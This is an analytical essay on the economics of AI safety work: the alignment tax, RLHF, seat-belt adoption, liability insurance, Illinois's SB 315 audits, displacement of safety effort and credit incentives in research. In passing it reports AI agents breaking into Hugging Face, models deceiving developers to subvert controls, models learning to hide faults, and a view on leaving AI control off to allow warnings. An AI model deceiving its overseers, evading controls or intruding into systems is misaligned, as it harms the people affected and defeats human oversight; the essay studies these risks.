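The expensive checking system is the hard case because nobody is keen to build or use it. Its prospects depend on what AI safety researchers call the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines this as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. This can include developers' time, computing power and worse performance as well as money. The tax ranges from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to the loss of all the system's performance, where the only choice is between an unaligned system and no useful system.

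Paul Christiano, who formerly ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, did much to shape how people use the idea. In an interview with Filan (2021), he called a system intent aligned if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". He also explained why people might keep using systems that are not intent aligned. If delegating work to AI is by far the most efficient way to get it done, people who doubt the systems have no attractive way to opt out, and giving them up together might be a very hard coordination problem. A modest tax could therefore be enough to deter companies from using aligned systems.

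Christiano distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax. One is to reduce it, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are already easier to align or by finding ways to align the kinds that companies prefer. The other is to get companies to pay it, which, as EA Forum's *Alignment tax* explains, can mean persuading a single company or helping a group of them coordinate so that they all pay.

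Suppose that an unaligned system costs $100 million to build and an aligned one of equal ability costs $130 million, so the alignment tax is $30 million. If the company would pay at most $10 million extra for alignment, it builds the unaligned system. Researchers could change that by bringing the tax down to $10 million, or a new law could do so by making alignment worth $30 million to the company. Research that cuts the tax to $15 million would not change the company's decision by itself, but a law would then need to make alignment worth only $15 million. A method that companies reject today can therefore still be worth improving, although the research could have no effect if the incentive to use it never increases.

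### Whether the tax can be negative

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post from AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, argues that some safety methods can make models more capable. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. RLHF made leading models less toxic and far more useful, so every major company adopted it, including those that may care little about catastrophe. The post quotes Anthropic's 2022 finding that this kind of training improved the abilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

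If that is right and other methods like it exist, the problem of use disappears, because competition would spread them. The replies to the post raise several difficulties. One commenter objected that comparing RLHF with no RLHF leaves out a third option, which is to use RLHF to make a model helpful without training it to be harmless. That version would probably be even more capable, since it would refuse less. In an invented example, the raw model completes 40 tasks out of 100, the helpful-only model 80, and the helpful and harmless model 77. Alignment seems to add 37 points when compared with the raw model, but it lowers the score by three when compared with the helpful-only model, which is what a reckless rival would actually release.

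AE Studio replied that some techniques inherently improve both safety and ability, and that RLHF is the best existing example. It pointed out that the difference between GPT-4 and its raw version goes well beyond refusals. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because most of the difference could come from the helpfulness training.

Another commenter pointed out that "tax" can mean two things. Even if alignment research makes AI more useful on average, a safe system of transformative power might still be harder to build than a dangerous one. AE Studio agreed. A third commenter complained that RLHF makes matters worse by hiding failures, since it trains models to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad. AE Studio thought this was false of current models, which without RLHF would explain to anyone how to make anthrax, but said it did not expect RLHF to keep working as models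 advance.

The post's second piece of evidence was OpenAI's o1, which it credited to rewarding each step of a model's reasoning. A reader noted that OpenAI had never said whether it trained o1 that way. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* has since repeated the general claim, using an analogy that is appealing but isn't evidence about AI. It compares alignment to the lightweight design of the F-16 fighter, which military leaders at first thought naive.

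So the case for a small tax is fairly good, at least for the behaviour that customers notice, but the case for a negative one is weak. A small tax may be low enough for a method to be used. Nobody can know a method's tax in advance, though, and some work that looks commercially hopeless may turn out to have a small one once somebody has tried it.

### Twenty-five years of unused seat belts

Incentives to use a method can also arrive long after the method does. In 1959 Volvo began fitting its cars with a three-point seat belt that its engineer Nils Bohlin had designed. It had one strap across the chest and lap, which a driver could fasten with one hand. Volvo patented the design and let other manufacturers use it for free. In 1967 Bohlin published an analysis of 28,000 Swedish accidents. He found that people without belts had died at every speed, but nobody wearing one had died in a crash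 at less than about 60 miles per hour.

From 1968, American rules required seat belts in new cars but didn't require anyone to wear them, and in the early 1980s only about one American in eight did. The first US state law requiring drivers to wear belts took effect in New York at the end of 1984, and other states followed. National use rose to about half by 1990, about 70% by 2000 and about 90% by 2016. In Britain, where a law for front seats took effect in January 1983, use rose from around 40% to over 90% almost immediately. The US road safety agency estimates that belts saved nearly 15,000 American lives in 2017 alone.

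Bohlin's seat belt was ready when the laws came, and so was the evidence that justified them. But judged by American habits in 1980, the invention would have seemed a disappointment. Regulators could not simply order people to change. In 1974 they required that new cars not start until the people in front had buckled up, and drivers hated this so much that Congress ended the requirement the same year.

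AI safety is at a disadvantage compared with seat belts in two ways. Much of the benefit of a safer AI system goes to strangers, whereas a seat belt protects the person who wears it. Bohlin also had data from thousands of crashes, but there will be no comparable data on a method for preventing a catastrophe that has never happened, at least until it is too late to matter. Waiting 25 years for use to catch up would also be a poor plan for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

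### Liability and insurance

Liability gives companies too little reason to use methods that prevent the largest disasters, because a bankrupt company cannot pay for the damage. Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy, because an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has reason to ask what the company is doing to prevent it.

Insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company that no longer bears a loss has less reason to avoid it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when the insurer's influence outweighs this effect. Insurers can monitor clients, charge careless ones more, refuse to cover anyone who ignores a safety code, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. But critics have also documented insurers doing harm by charging too little to win business, or by encouraging clients to tick boxes and hide information.

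Trout sees little room for improvement where a product hurts its own buyers, since the market already punishes that, and much more where catastrophic accidents hurt other people. He places leading AI companies in the second category and adds that high starting costs and spillovers to rivals hold back their safety research. He proposes a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The law would bar a company from insuring itself through a subsidiary. He does not expect any of this to happen without a mandate. Trout works for an AI insurer and so has an interest in the conclusion, although his employer did not fund the article.

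A mutual of this kind would be well suited to funding research that no single developer wants to pay for. If a new method made every developer's systems less likely to cause a disaster, the mutual would save on claims from all of them. The benefits to competitors that deter a single company from funding the research would therefore save the mutual money.

Insurance premiums alone would give AI companies too little incentive to reduce the risk of rare disasters. Baker's $5 trillion cyberattack, for example, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. A fair premium for full cover would be $500 million, and a method that halved the risk would save the company $250 million if the insurer could verify that it worked. But no insurer could pay out $5 trillion. If the law required, say, $50 billion of cover, the fair premium would be $5 million and the same method would save $2.5 million, which a large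 AI company would hardly notice. For rare disasters, insurers would therefore influence companies mostly through the conditions they set for cover. If a company needs cover to operate, the insurer can insist on a method whatever its effect on the premium.

Trout also cites Benjamin Gil Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, under which the other leading AI companies would pay whatever a bankrupt one could not. Each company would then have a reason to monitor its rivals and share safety methods with them that it might otherwise keep secret. However, careful companies would pay for careless ones, and the companies' combined assets might still not cover the liability.

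### Audit duties in Illinois

Legislators have moved faster on audits than on insurance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first US state to require AI developers to hire independent auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that this law and similar ones in California and New York together set a national standard in practice, because developers operate in all three states.

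The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) places its main duties on developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An outside auditor must check every year whether the developer has complied. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

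This could create demand for research that companies would not otherwise have funded. A framework has to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", uses outsiders to test its safeguards, and manages the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. Once a method becomes standard practice, it therefore belongs in documents that an auditor reads.

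The demand may not be very strong. Developers write their own frameworks and choose their own thresholds, so an auditor can confirm that a company kept its promises without finding that the promises were adequate. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these fines. One provision could even discourage research into deception by models, because a company that never looks for it will have less to report. The provision requires a developer to report within 72 hours if a model deceives the developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

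Audits are also only as good as the tests available to auditors. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told Capitol News Illinois that nobody had done this type of audit before, and that she feared it would become "a security blanket". Her members would rather not face conflicting state rules, but her worry is reasonable, and it is a reason for someone to develop better tests before 2028.

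On 30 November, Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* still listed SB 315 among the measures taking effect on 1 January. Its whistleblower protections begin then, and its audits a year later. The law's long-term position is less certain. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) describes executive orders that try to limit states' power to pass AI laws. In November, CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reported that Pritzker wanted the incoming Congress to require risk assessment and testing nationally without overriding the states. The leading companies' accord with the White House mentions external audits but is voluntary. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* noted in late November that several bipartisan bills would make audits compulsory nationwide, but none had become law.

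### Incentives that arrive with an accident

Accidents can change incentives faster than legislatures do. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) compared AI with the mortgage products behind the 2008 financial crisis, which insiders had warned about for years while neither executives nor regulators acted. He thought a "wake-up moment" for AI was likely within one to three years, perhaps a cyberattack on infrastructure or an agent that nearly copied itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (see *Judging in advance which safety work companies will do*).

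Fox thought safety advocates should act while the public pays little attention. AI companies have reason to use that time to make themselves indispensable to the economy and the armed forces, so that governments find it harder to restrain them later. He wanted governments to spend much more on alignment research in the meantime, since it is cheap and needs little public support. After an accident, companies and regulators will want something they can use within weeks, and research that starts then will not be ready. However, his plan assumes that the first serious accident leaves time to prevent the worst ones.

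## What one more person adds when companies would do the work anyway

Fox wants governments to pay for research before companies feel any need for it. But companies already want plenty of safety work and employ people to do it. According to step 3 of the simple argument, a person who joins such work changes little. Whether that is true depends on what other people would have done without her.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person does the work and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a company is hiring one person to look for dangerous faults in its models. Ann would find 12 a year, and the runner-up, Ben, would find 10. If Ben would have started on the same day, Ann's impact in the job is 2 faults a year, not 12. If the company would have taken six months to hire him, he would have found only 5 in the first year, so her impact that year is 7. Ann's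 impact also depends on what Ben does instead. If he takes another safety job that would have stayed vacant, she can add whatever he finds there to her own impact. If he works on making models more capable, she adds nothing and may have to subtract something.

Displacement is the share of added effort that others cancel by doing less. If a donor adds $2 million of safety work and a company responds by cutting $1 million of its own, displacement is 50%.

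### How outside work can leave the total unchanged

The company in the earlier example wanted $4 million worth of work on a safety task, although society needed $100 million. It has no reason to raise the total above $4 million, whoever pays for it, so if a donor provides some of the work, the company has less left to buy.

| Outside work | Company then spends | Total | Added to the total | Displacement |
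|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4m | $4m | – | – |
| $3m, identical to the company's | $1m | $4m | $0 | 100% |
| $10m, identical to the company's | $0 | $10m | $6m | 40% |
| $3m, half as useful to the company | $2.5m | $5.5m | $1.5m | 50% |

In the second row, the donor's $3 million adds no safety work. In effect, she has given the company $3 million to spend on anything it likes. A $10 million gift adds safety work only because the company cannot cut its own spending below zero. The first $4 million still adds nothing, and the remaining $6 million all pays for additional work.

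In the last row, the company finds a dollar of outside work only half as useful as a dollar of its own, so $3 million of outside work replaces only $1.5 million of company spending. If society values the outside work in full, society's benefit rises from $40 million to about $47 million on the curve used earlier.

Displacement is therefore lowest for the work that companies value least, but companies are also least likely to use that work once it exists. The best opportunities for an outsider are methods that companies would use but would rather not pay for, such as the cheap public test in the earlier table.

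The reasoning comes from *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986), which models people who contribute voluntarily to something that benefits them all. It shows that moving a little wealth from one contributor to another does not change the total contributed. Larger transfers do change it, because they change who contributes. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), a set of lecture slides, applies the same reasoning to a government that taxes the contributors and spends the money on the same good. Like the donor's first $4 million, the government's spending does not raise the total until private contributions have fallen to zero.

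This result depends on contributors caring only about the total, not who provided it. Andreoni tested it in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* by taxing participants in a contribution game and putting the money towards the common good. In theory they should have cut their own contributions by the full amount of the tax, but they cut them by less. Andreoni took this as evidence that people get some private benefit from contributing. Chung (2024), in *Differentiated Public Goods*, writes that the pattern also holds outside the laboratory and lists it among three long-standing puzzles about public goods. Barbieri and Malueg extended the 1986 model to contributors with private information and found that displacement can then be less than, equal to or more than one-for-one.

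Companies differ from participants in an experiment, but they too can gain from doing the work themselves. A company can show its own safety team to recruits and regulators, and its engineers learn things they would not learn from somebody else's paper. Outside work is then an imperfect substitute even when it is technically identical, as in the last row of the table.

### The equilibrium argument

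The simple argument has a more careful version, which treats a company's safety spending as an equilibrium, a level to which spending returns after something disturbs it:

1. Safety work earns a company something, because it protects the brand and makes lawsuits and regulation less likely.
2. The company pays for safety work until another dollar spent on it would earn no more than another dollar spent on making models more capable.
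3. If somebody else supplies commercially useful safety work, the company reaches that point with less spending of its own.
4. The total therefore stays roughly where it was, and whoever supplied the work had a counterfactual impact of about zero.

Premise 2 is stricter than the rule in the earlier example, where the company compared safety spending with keeping its money. If another dollar of capabilities research brings in two dollars, and the company cannot afford everything it wants, it will stop at $1 million of safety work instead of $4 million.

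The conclusion applies to donors and outside researchers as well as employees, and the impact of one more person could be slightly negative. If a company would otherwise have paid more for somebody equally good, the person who takes the job saves the company money, and it will probably spend most of the savings on capabilities. An outsider who publishes useful work saves money for every company that uses it. These effects are probably small, because safety is a small part of AI companies' spending.

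Safety work at AI companies can still be useful even if this argument is right. The argument covers only commercially useful work, so it hardly applies to research on catastrophes that no customer worries about. Some companies may also pay for safety because they care about it, and a person who cares about catastrophe may do a job better than the company's interests require.

**Fixed budgets.** Premise 3 assumes that a company adjusts its safety spending whenever the return on it changes, but many organisations give a safety team a fixed budget and number of posts for the year. If an outsider finishes one of the team's projects, the head of the team is more likely to start another than to return the money. Suppose the team has $4 million and an outsider does $3 million of its planned work. The team moves $3 million to the next task on its list, so $7 million of safety work gets done and displacement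 is zero. Executives may eventually notice and cut the next budget, but the extra work will already have been done. Somebody who joins the team adds less than an outsider doing the same work, because she fills a post that would have gone to somebody else and adds only the difference between her work and that person's.

A company can easily replace someone only if other people can do the same work. When few can, the vacancy stays open or a weaker candidate fills it, and Ann's impact is closer to 12 faults than to 2. Scarcity reduces a donor's impact, however. If a fixed number of people can do the research, a donor who creates ten posts will fill them with people who would have done similar work elsewhere, and she may also drive up salaries. Training somebody new adds a researcher without taking one from another team.

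Work that somebody would have done eventually can still be worth doing sooner. Suppose a method would prevent $100 million of harm a year, and a company would have developed it in 18 months anyway. An outsider who publishes it today prevents $150 million of harm in the meantime. She also lets other researchers start building on it earlier. Her impact would be about zero only if the company had been about to finish.

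Someone who cares about safety may do a job better than the person the company would otherwise have hired. An engineer who wants only to satisfy her manager can train a model until it passes the tests, while one who worries about deception may ask whether the training has removed the bad behaviour or taught the model to hide it. Hiring the second engineer instead of the first could have a large impact even with the same budget and number of staff, but only if the company lets her act on her concern. If she reports just before a release that the model has failed a test, her manager may listen, or may give the test to someone more accommodating.

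The argument is most convincing for routine work that pays soon, in a field with many qualified applicants. It is much weaker where companies would be years late or can't find qualified people. "Roughly zero" is a reasonable first estimate for the tenth team working on chatbot refusals, but a poor one for safety work in general.

### Safety effort as a thermostat

A second equilibrium argument concerns what happens after the work has succeeded. A person who lights a fire in a room with a thermostat doesn't make it much warmer, because the boiler switches off. Safety effort might work similarly:

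1. Visible failures of AI systems make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risks.
2. Greater awareness leads to more safety effort, including regulation.
3. More effort leads to fewer visible failures, so awareness fades and effort falls.
4. Safety effort that prevents visible failures therefore reduces the effort that others make later.

This could cancel the benefit even of work that no company would otherwise have done. Effort settles at the level that seems adequate given the failures people have seen, and that level may be far too low if AI systems have learned to hide their faults.

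Failures prompt correction slowly and unevenly. They can build up unseen and then appear all at once, and governments may do too much or too little in response. The argument also doesn't apply to some work because it hardly affects today's failures, such as ambitious research on aligning much more capable systems, or on ways to check whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty.

The more strongly companies and governments react to visible failures, the more of the benefit disappears. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there would be 20 visible failures a year without any safety work, and that each $1 million spent on it prevents two. Companies and governments together spend $0.5 million for each failure they see, so they settle at $5 million of spending and 10 failures. If donors then add $4 million, failures fall to 6, companies and governments cut their spending to $3 million,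 and total spending rises from $5 million to $7 million. The donors' $4 million has displaced $2 million of other spending, or 50%. If companies and governments reacted ten times as strongly, displacement would be 91%.

Displacement reaches 100% only if people tolerate a fixed number of failures and adjust their effort until they are back at that number. That seems unlikely for AI, because laws, staff and security systems tend to outlast the alarm that produced them. American seat-belt laws, for example, stayed in force while road deaths fell. People's tendency to relax as failures become rarer is therefore a good reason to expect some displacement, but not complete displacement.

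### Whether fewer warnings could be worse

Some people go further and think that preventing visible failures may do harm. They argue that while AI systems are too weak to take over the world even without restraints, a failure is survivable and may frighten governments into a treaty or strict laws. Later, systems may be able to take over unless people use AI control, meaning safeguards that limit the damage a model can do even if it is trying to cause harm. Later still, these safeguards would no longer be enough, and preventing a takeover would depend on whether the systems were aligned. On this view, companies should ideally leave AI control off in the early period, so that it doesn't suppress warnings, and have it working by the time they need it.

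There is some evidence that warnings produce a political response. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called the Hugging Face break-in a turning point. *AI #179 Part 2* (thezvi) reports that two members of Congress afterwards introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and that one of them cited the incident as a reason. But introducing a bill is easy, and warnings are more likely to lead to good laws if somebody has already prepared those laws. This is a reason to fund policy work, which doesn't require anyone to leave a model unguarded.

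The case for letting warnings happen has serious problems. Nobody knows when the early period ends. Holding back safeguards for too long could allow the catastrophe they were meant to prevent, whereas using them too early would at most prevent some warnings. Safeguards also take time to install and debug, so a company that has never used them may not have them working when it needs them. The people hurt by a preventable failure also have not agreed to serve as a warning.

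A visible failure may not lead to a deep fix either. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) answers the closely related complaint that human-feedback training covers up problems and so lets people avoid solving them properly. He thinks this complaint rests on "an unreasonably optimistic model about how superficial problems force people into pursuing deep fixes". In his view, people who run into a problem that human feedback can fix will use human feedback then, or some cruder patch. The same could happen after an accident.

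Researchers can also produce warnings on purpose. Christiano points out that they can still train models without human feedback, or with feedback from weak supervisors whose mistakes stronger ones can catch, to study what goes wrong. They can study deception in a similar way with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to deceive. A laboratory result will frighten politicians less than a real break-in, but it hurts nobody. Even if some warnings are worth having, it makes more sense to demonstrate failures in the laboratory than to let them happen in the world.

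### What happened when governments funded research

Governments have paid for research alongside companies for decades, so economists can check whether companies respond by doing less of their own. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviews 35 years of such studies, most of them about public contracts and grants to industrial firms. Of 33 sets of results, 11 found that public money replaced private money overall. These included 9 of the 19 from studies of single firms or parts of firms, but only 2 of the 14 from studies of whole industries or economies.

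The industry figures probably overstate how much public funding increases company research. When a scientific breakthrough makes a field promising, governments and companies both spend more on it, so it can seem as if the public spending caused the company spending. Public money can also make research more expensive. David and colleagues cite Austan Goolsbee's finding that US government research spending raised the wages of scientists and engineers. Companies that pay more for the same scientists report higher research spending without doing any more research.

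Results also depend on which firms a study includes. In 1957 David Blank and George Stigler found that, among 1,564 American firms, those with government contracts had a smaller share of their staff doing privately funded research. When they included only firms that did some research, the difference almost disappeared. Among firms with more than 5,000 employees, it reversed. Paul David and colleagues doubted that there was one right answer and thought it more useful to ask when public money replaces private money. They suggested that this happens when officials who want to show successes pick projects that companies would have found profitable anyway. A donor who wants every AI company to use her grantees' work could easily make the same mistake.

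The study in their review closest to outside AI safety research is Toole's, on drugs. He compared publicly funded basic research done outside the industry, in universities and institutes, with drug companies' own spending in seven areas of medicine over 15 years. Where the stock of public research was 10% larger, companies spent about 5% more, but only after six to eight years. A separate, less encouraging study of 208 industrial laboratories found that public academic research led companies to spend more on learning about academic research, but not on learning from other sources.

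All these studies have to account for the possibility that promising fields attract both public and private money. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) handles this well by using defence spending. Defence budgets rise and fall because of wars, elections and terrorist attacks, and those changes affect aerospace far more than textiles. The paper divides each country's total change in defence research spending among industries in fixed proportions, which predicts how much public research money an industry will receive for reasons that have little to do with how promising it is. The study covers 26 industries in rich countries over 23 years, and French firms between 1980 and 2015.

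Moretti and colleagues (2025) found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to increase the research they paid for themselves by 5–6%. Displacement was therefore negative, meaning that public funding added to private spending instead of replacing it. In the American aerospace industry, about $3.0 billion of defence research in 2002 produced an estimated $1.9 billion of extra private research, or 64 cents for each public dollar. Companies in the same industry in other countries also spent more. Moretti and colleagues don't claim that defence research is the best way to stimulate innovation, since they did not compare it with other policies.

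They give three reasons why public research might attract private money. It can pay for laboratories and training that companies then use for their own projects, it can produce knowledge that other firms build on, and it can help firms that can't borrow. The last reason hardly applies to AI companies that raise billions of dollars from investors, but the first two might. For example, if a non-profit builds a good set of tests for deception, every company can run experiments that it would not have paid to set up from scratch.

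Still, the comparison with defence overstates how much private money AI safety work would attract. A firm that learns to build a better engine for the air force may also be able to sell one to an airline, but a method that mainly protects people who aren't a company's customers gives it nothing to sell. The extra private money also might not go to safety, because a company whose products improve through outside research may respond by building more products.

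These studies make it hard to assume that outside research changes nothing. But they can't provide a displacement figure for AI safety, because they covered industries whose research led to sales and mostly measured spending rather than the kind of research it funded.

### The dispute over human feedback

RLHF is the best test case because it began as safety research and became part of a very successful product. Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. He expected it to fail eventually, since people cannot judge every action of a highly capable system and a deceptive one might behave well until it was too late. But most researchers he talked to thought that learning from expensive human judgements was impractical for much more mundane reasons, so they had no interest in the deeper problems. He wanted to solve the mundane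 problems first so that researchers would start working on the rest.

By 2019 a team at OpenAI under Geoffrey Irving had made the method work on language models. Christiano took over the team when Irving left, and its next results looked good enough to use in products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

Christiano thinks the early work was valuable because researchers learn more by building a simple solution and watching it fail than by arguing about how it might fail, and because more ambitious proposals use the same components. One such proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He also thinks the work did little to speed up AI, because simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good examples, worked nearly as well, and somebody would have used human feedback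 anyway by the time it mattered commercially.

A commenter Christiano calls Oliver disagreed strongly. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and credited most of that to human feedback. He did not accept that others were about to do the same, because the only other leading laboratory with its own system for human feedback was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Christiano suggested that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done it regardless. Oliver replied that Schulman was motivated by safety and might have stopped if convinced that the work would speed up commercial AI.

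Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. People would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He suggested asking how much investment the work had brought forward, and by how long.

Once they did so, they were closer than they had seemed. Oliver put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would arrive 1–4 weeks later without the release of ChatGPT, while Oliver estimated 8–16 weeks. Oliver credited human feedback with at least half of that effect, or at least 4–8 weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work on human feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". All these figures are guesses that neither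 man could check.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about what OpenAI would have used instead of human feedback. Both men assumed that companies would build chatbots. Christiano thought that training a chatbot on good example conversations would have had much the same effect, and that human feedback was coming sooner or later. Oliver thought example conversations were a much poorer substitute because they gave a company less control over what the chatbot might say. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023, Oliver took this as support for his view, since Microsoft seemed to have trained it without human feedback. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models trained without human feedback did not.

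Another commenter on Christiano's post argued that his work made no difference if others would have developed human feedback anyway, and that he was to blame for speeding up AI if they would not have. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main effect anybody has in most of science and engineering. He added that even if nobody else would have done the work, the harm would still have to be weighed against the benefits.

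Christiano was right to reject the dilemma, but his answer applies to the benefits as well. If human feedback would have arrived two years later without him, he brought forward two years of safety research along with two years of commercial use. He cannot dismiss the commercial effect as inevitable and still claim the whole value of the research, nor can his critics dismiss the research as inevitable and still blame him for the whole commercial effect. His impact depends on how much good the head start did. He had expected methods that build on human feedback, such as debate, to start working on fairly small models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up work had little success even with models as large as GPT-3. He called this the most compelling argument against his impact, since he could have worked on something else until larger models arrived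 and other people had done the basic work.

In 2017 few companies had any commercial reason to train language models on human judgements, so a researcher who did it displaced almost nobody. After ChatGPT, every company with a chatbot had a reason, so one more person improving its everyday answers probably displaced somebody else. Christiano still wanted people to work on human feedback in 2023, but he thought each project needed its own argument that it would address an important failure. His examples included tasks whose results people cannot easily judge, models that seem to have information that their answers leave out, and failures too rare to show up in training but too serious to allow even once. A chatbot company has some reason to work on all of these, but much less reason than it has to fix the answers its customers complain about every day.

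## Credit, prestige and careers as incentives

People do research for credit as well as money, so a subject can be crowded even if it has no commercial value. Christiano had little competition on human feedback in 2017, when neither companies nor most researchers thought it was very promising. If researchers had admired the idea, he might have had plenty of competition even without company funding.

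Credit is recognition from other researchers, mostly through citations, prizes and invitations. It indirectly pays for a researcher's career, even though nobody buys her findings. A university hires her because other people cite her papers, a foundation gives her a grant, and good students apply to join her group.

Adversarial examples show how crowded such a subject can get. These are inputs, often images, altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but an AI system mistakes a panda for a gibbon. Researchers have written thousands of papers about them since 2013. Few customers ask for protection against invisible changes, since an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign. But the puzzle is striking, and anyone with a modest computer can test a new attack or defence in a few weeks.

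Anyone who measures neglect by company spending will therefore greatly overestimate how neglected some subjects are. If 50 company employees and 2,000 academics work on a problem, one more person raises the effort by about 0.05%, not the 2% you would get by counting only company employees.

### Kitcher's two methods

Researchers who compete for credit may also spread themselves across problems better than researchers who don't care about it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued this with a story about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess by building models, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work. If each chemist picks the likelier method, they all pick X-rays, and they never find the structure if only model-building would have worked.

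Kitcher used symbols, but an example with invented numbers is easier to follow. In one of his formulas, a method with n people working on it has this chance of success:

chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are 20 chemists, p is 50% for X-rays and 30% for model-building, and k is 0.3 for both. Each chemist who joins a method then closes about a quarter of the gap between its current chance of success and its maximum. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the chance that either succeeds is the sum of their separate chances.

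| Chemists on X-rays | Chemists building models | X-rays succeed | Model-building succeeds | Somebody finds the structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 13 | 7 | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| 11 | 9 | 48% | 28% | 76% |

The best split is 11 people on X-rays and nine on the other method. Moving those nine to X-rays would add only two points to the X-ray method's chance and lose all 28 points from the other's.

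Now suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all 20 use X-rays, each has a 2.5% chance of the prize. A chemist who switches to building models has a 7.8% chance, because she is the only one using that method. Others follow her until nobody can gain by switching, which happens when 13 use X-rays and 7 build models. Together they have a 75% chance of finding the structure, compared with 50% for the high-minded chemists.

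The chemists stop just short of the best split because each considers her own chance of winning the prize. If one more chemist moved from X-rays to model-building, the community's chance of success would rise by about 0.6 percentage points, but her own chance of winning would fall from 3.8% to 3.4%. A chemist who considered only where she would add most to the community's chance would make that move. This is the reasoning behind neglectedness, and in this example it leads to the best split.

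Credit works less well when a method needs a critical mass. Kitcher also considers such methods, where the first few people achieve very little and later arrivals much more. Suppose the same 20 chemists have the same maximum chances, but each method needs seven people to reach its full potential. If everyone works on X-rays, each chemist still has a 2.5% chance of the prize. One who switches alone has only a 1.7% chance, so nobody switches. If five switch together, they have a 24% chance between them, or 4.8% each. Kitcher concludes that a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once may help the community, even though she is something of an autocrat. A donor could do the same for an empty area of safety research by funding five people to start together, since a grant to only one of them might achieve almost nothing.

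Researchers also pursue unpopular methods for reasons other than credit. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, and most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that they drift, but Alexander du Toit kept developing it. Kitcher thinks it was good for geology that a few people did so, whether or not their choice was reasonable given what they knew. He lists stubbornness and national loyalty among the traits that can help. A researcher who works on an unfashionable safety problem because she fears a catastrophe may help her field in the same way.

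### Paying only the first discoverer

Under the priority rule, science usually gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if somebody else was a week behind. This can seem harsh, and a scientist writing in *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* describes a persistent anxiety that another laboratory would publish first and a year of work would be wasted. The same article notes that the rule gives people a reason to share findings quickly.

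Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends the rule as a way of allocating researchers. A second discovery usually adds little, so society shouldn't reward it much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival group has an 80% chance of solving a problem and will finish first if it succeeds. A researcher could join the race, with a 60% chance of solving the problem herself, or work on an equally important, unstudied problem with a 30% chance. If every success earned full credit, she would join the race. Under the priority rule, she gets credit there only if she succeeds and her rivals fail, which has a 12% chance (60% × 20%). She therefore chooses the unstudied problem. This is also better for society, because her chance of making a discovery that nobody else would have made is 30% instead of 12%.

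The argument depends on later successes being worth little, which is not true of everything in AI safety. If one group finds a way to detect deceptive models and another later finds a quite different way, the second method is valuable because it may catch models that the first misses. Reviewers may still treat it as unoriginal.

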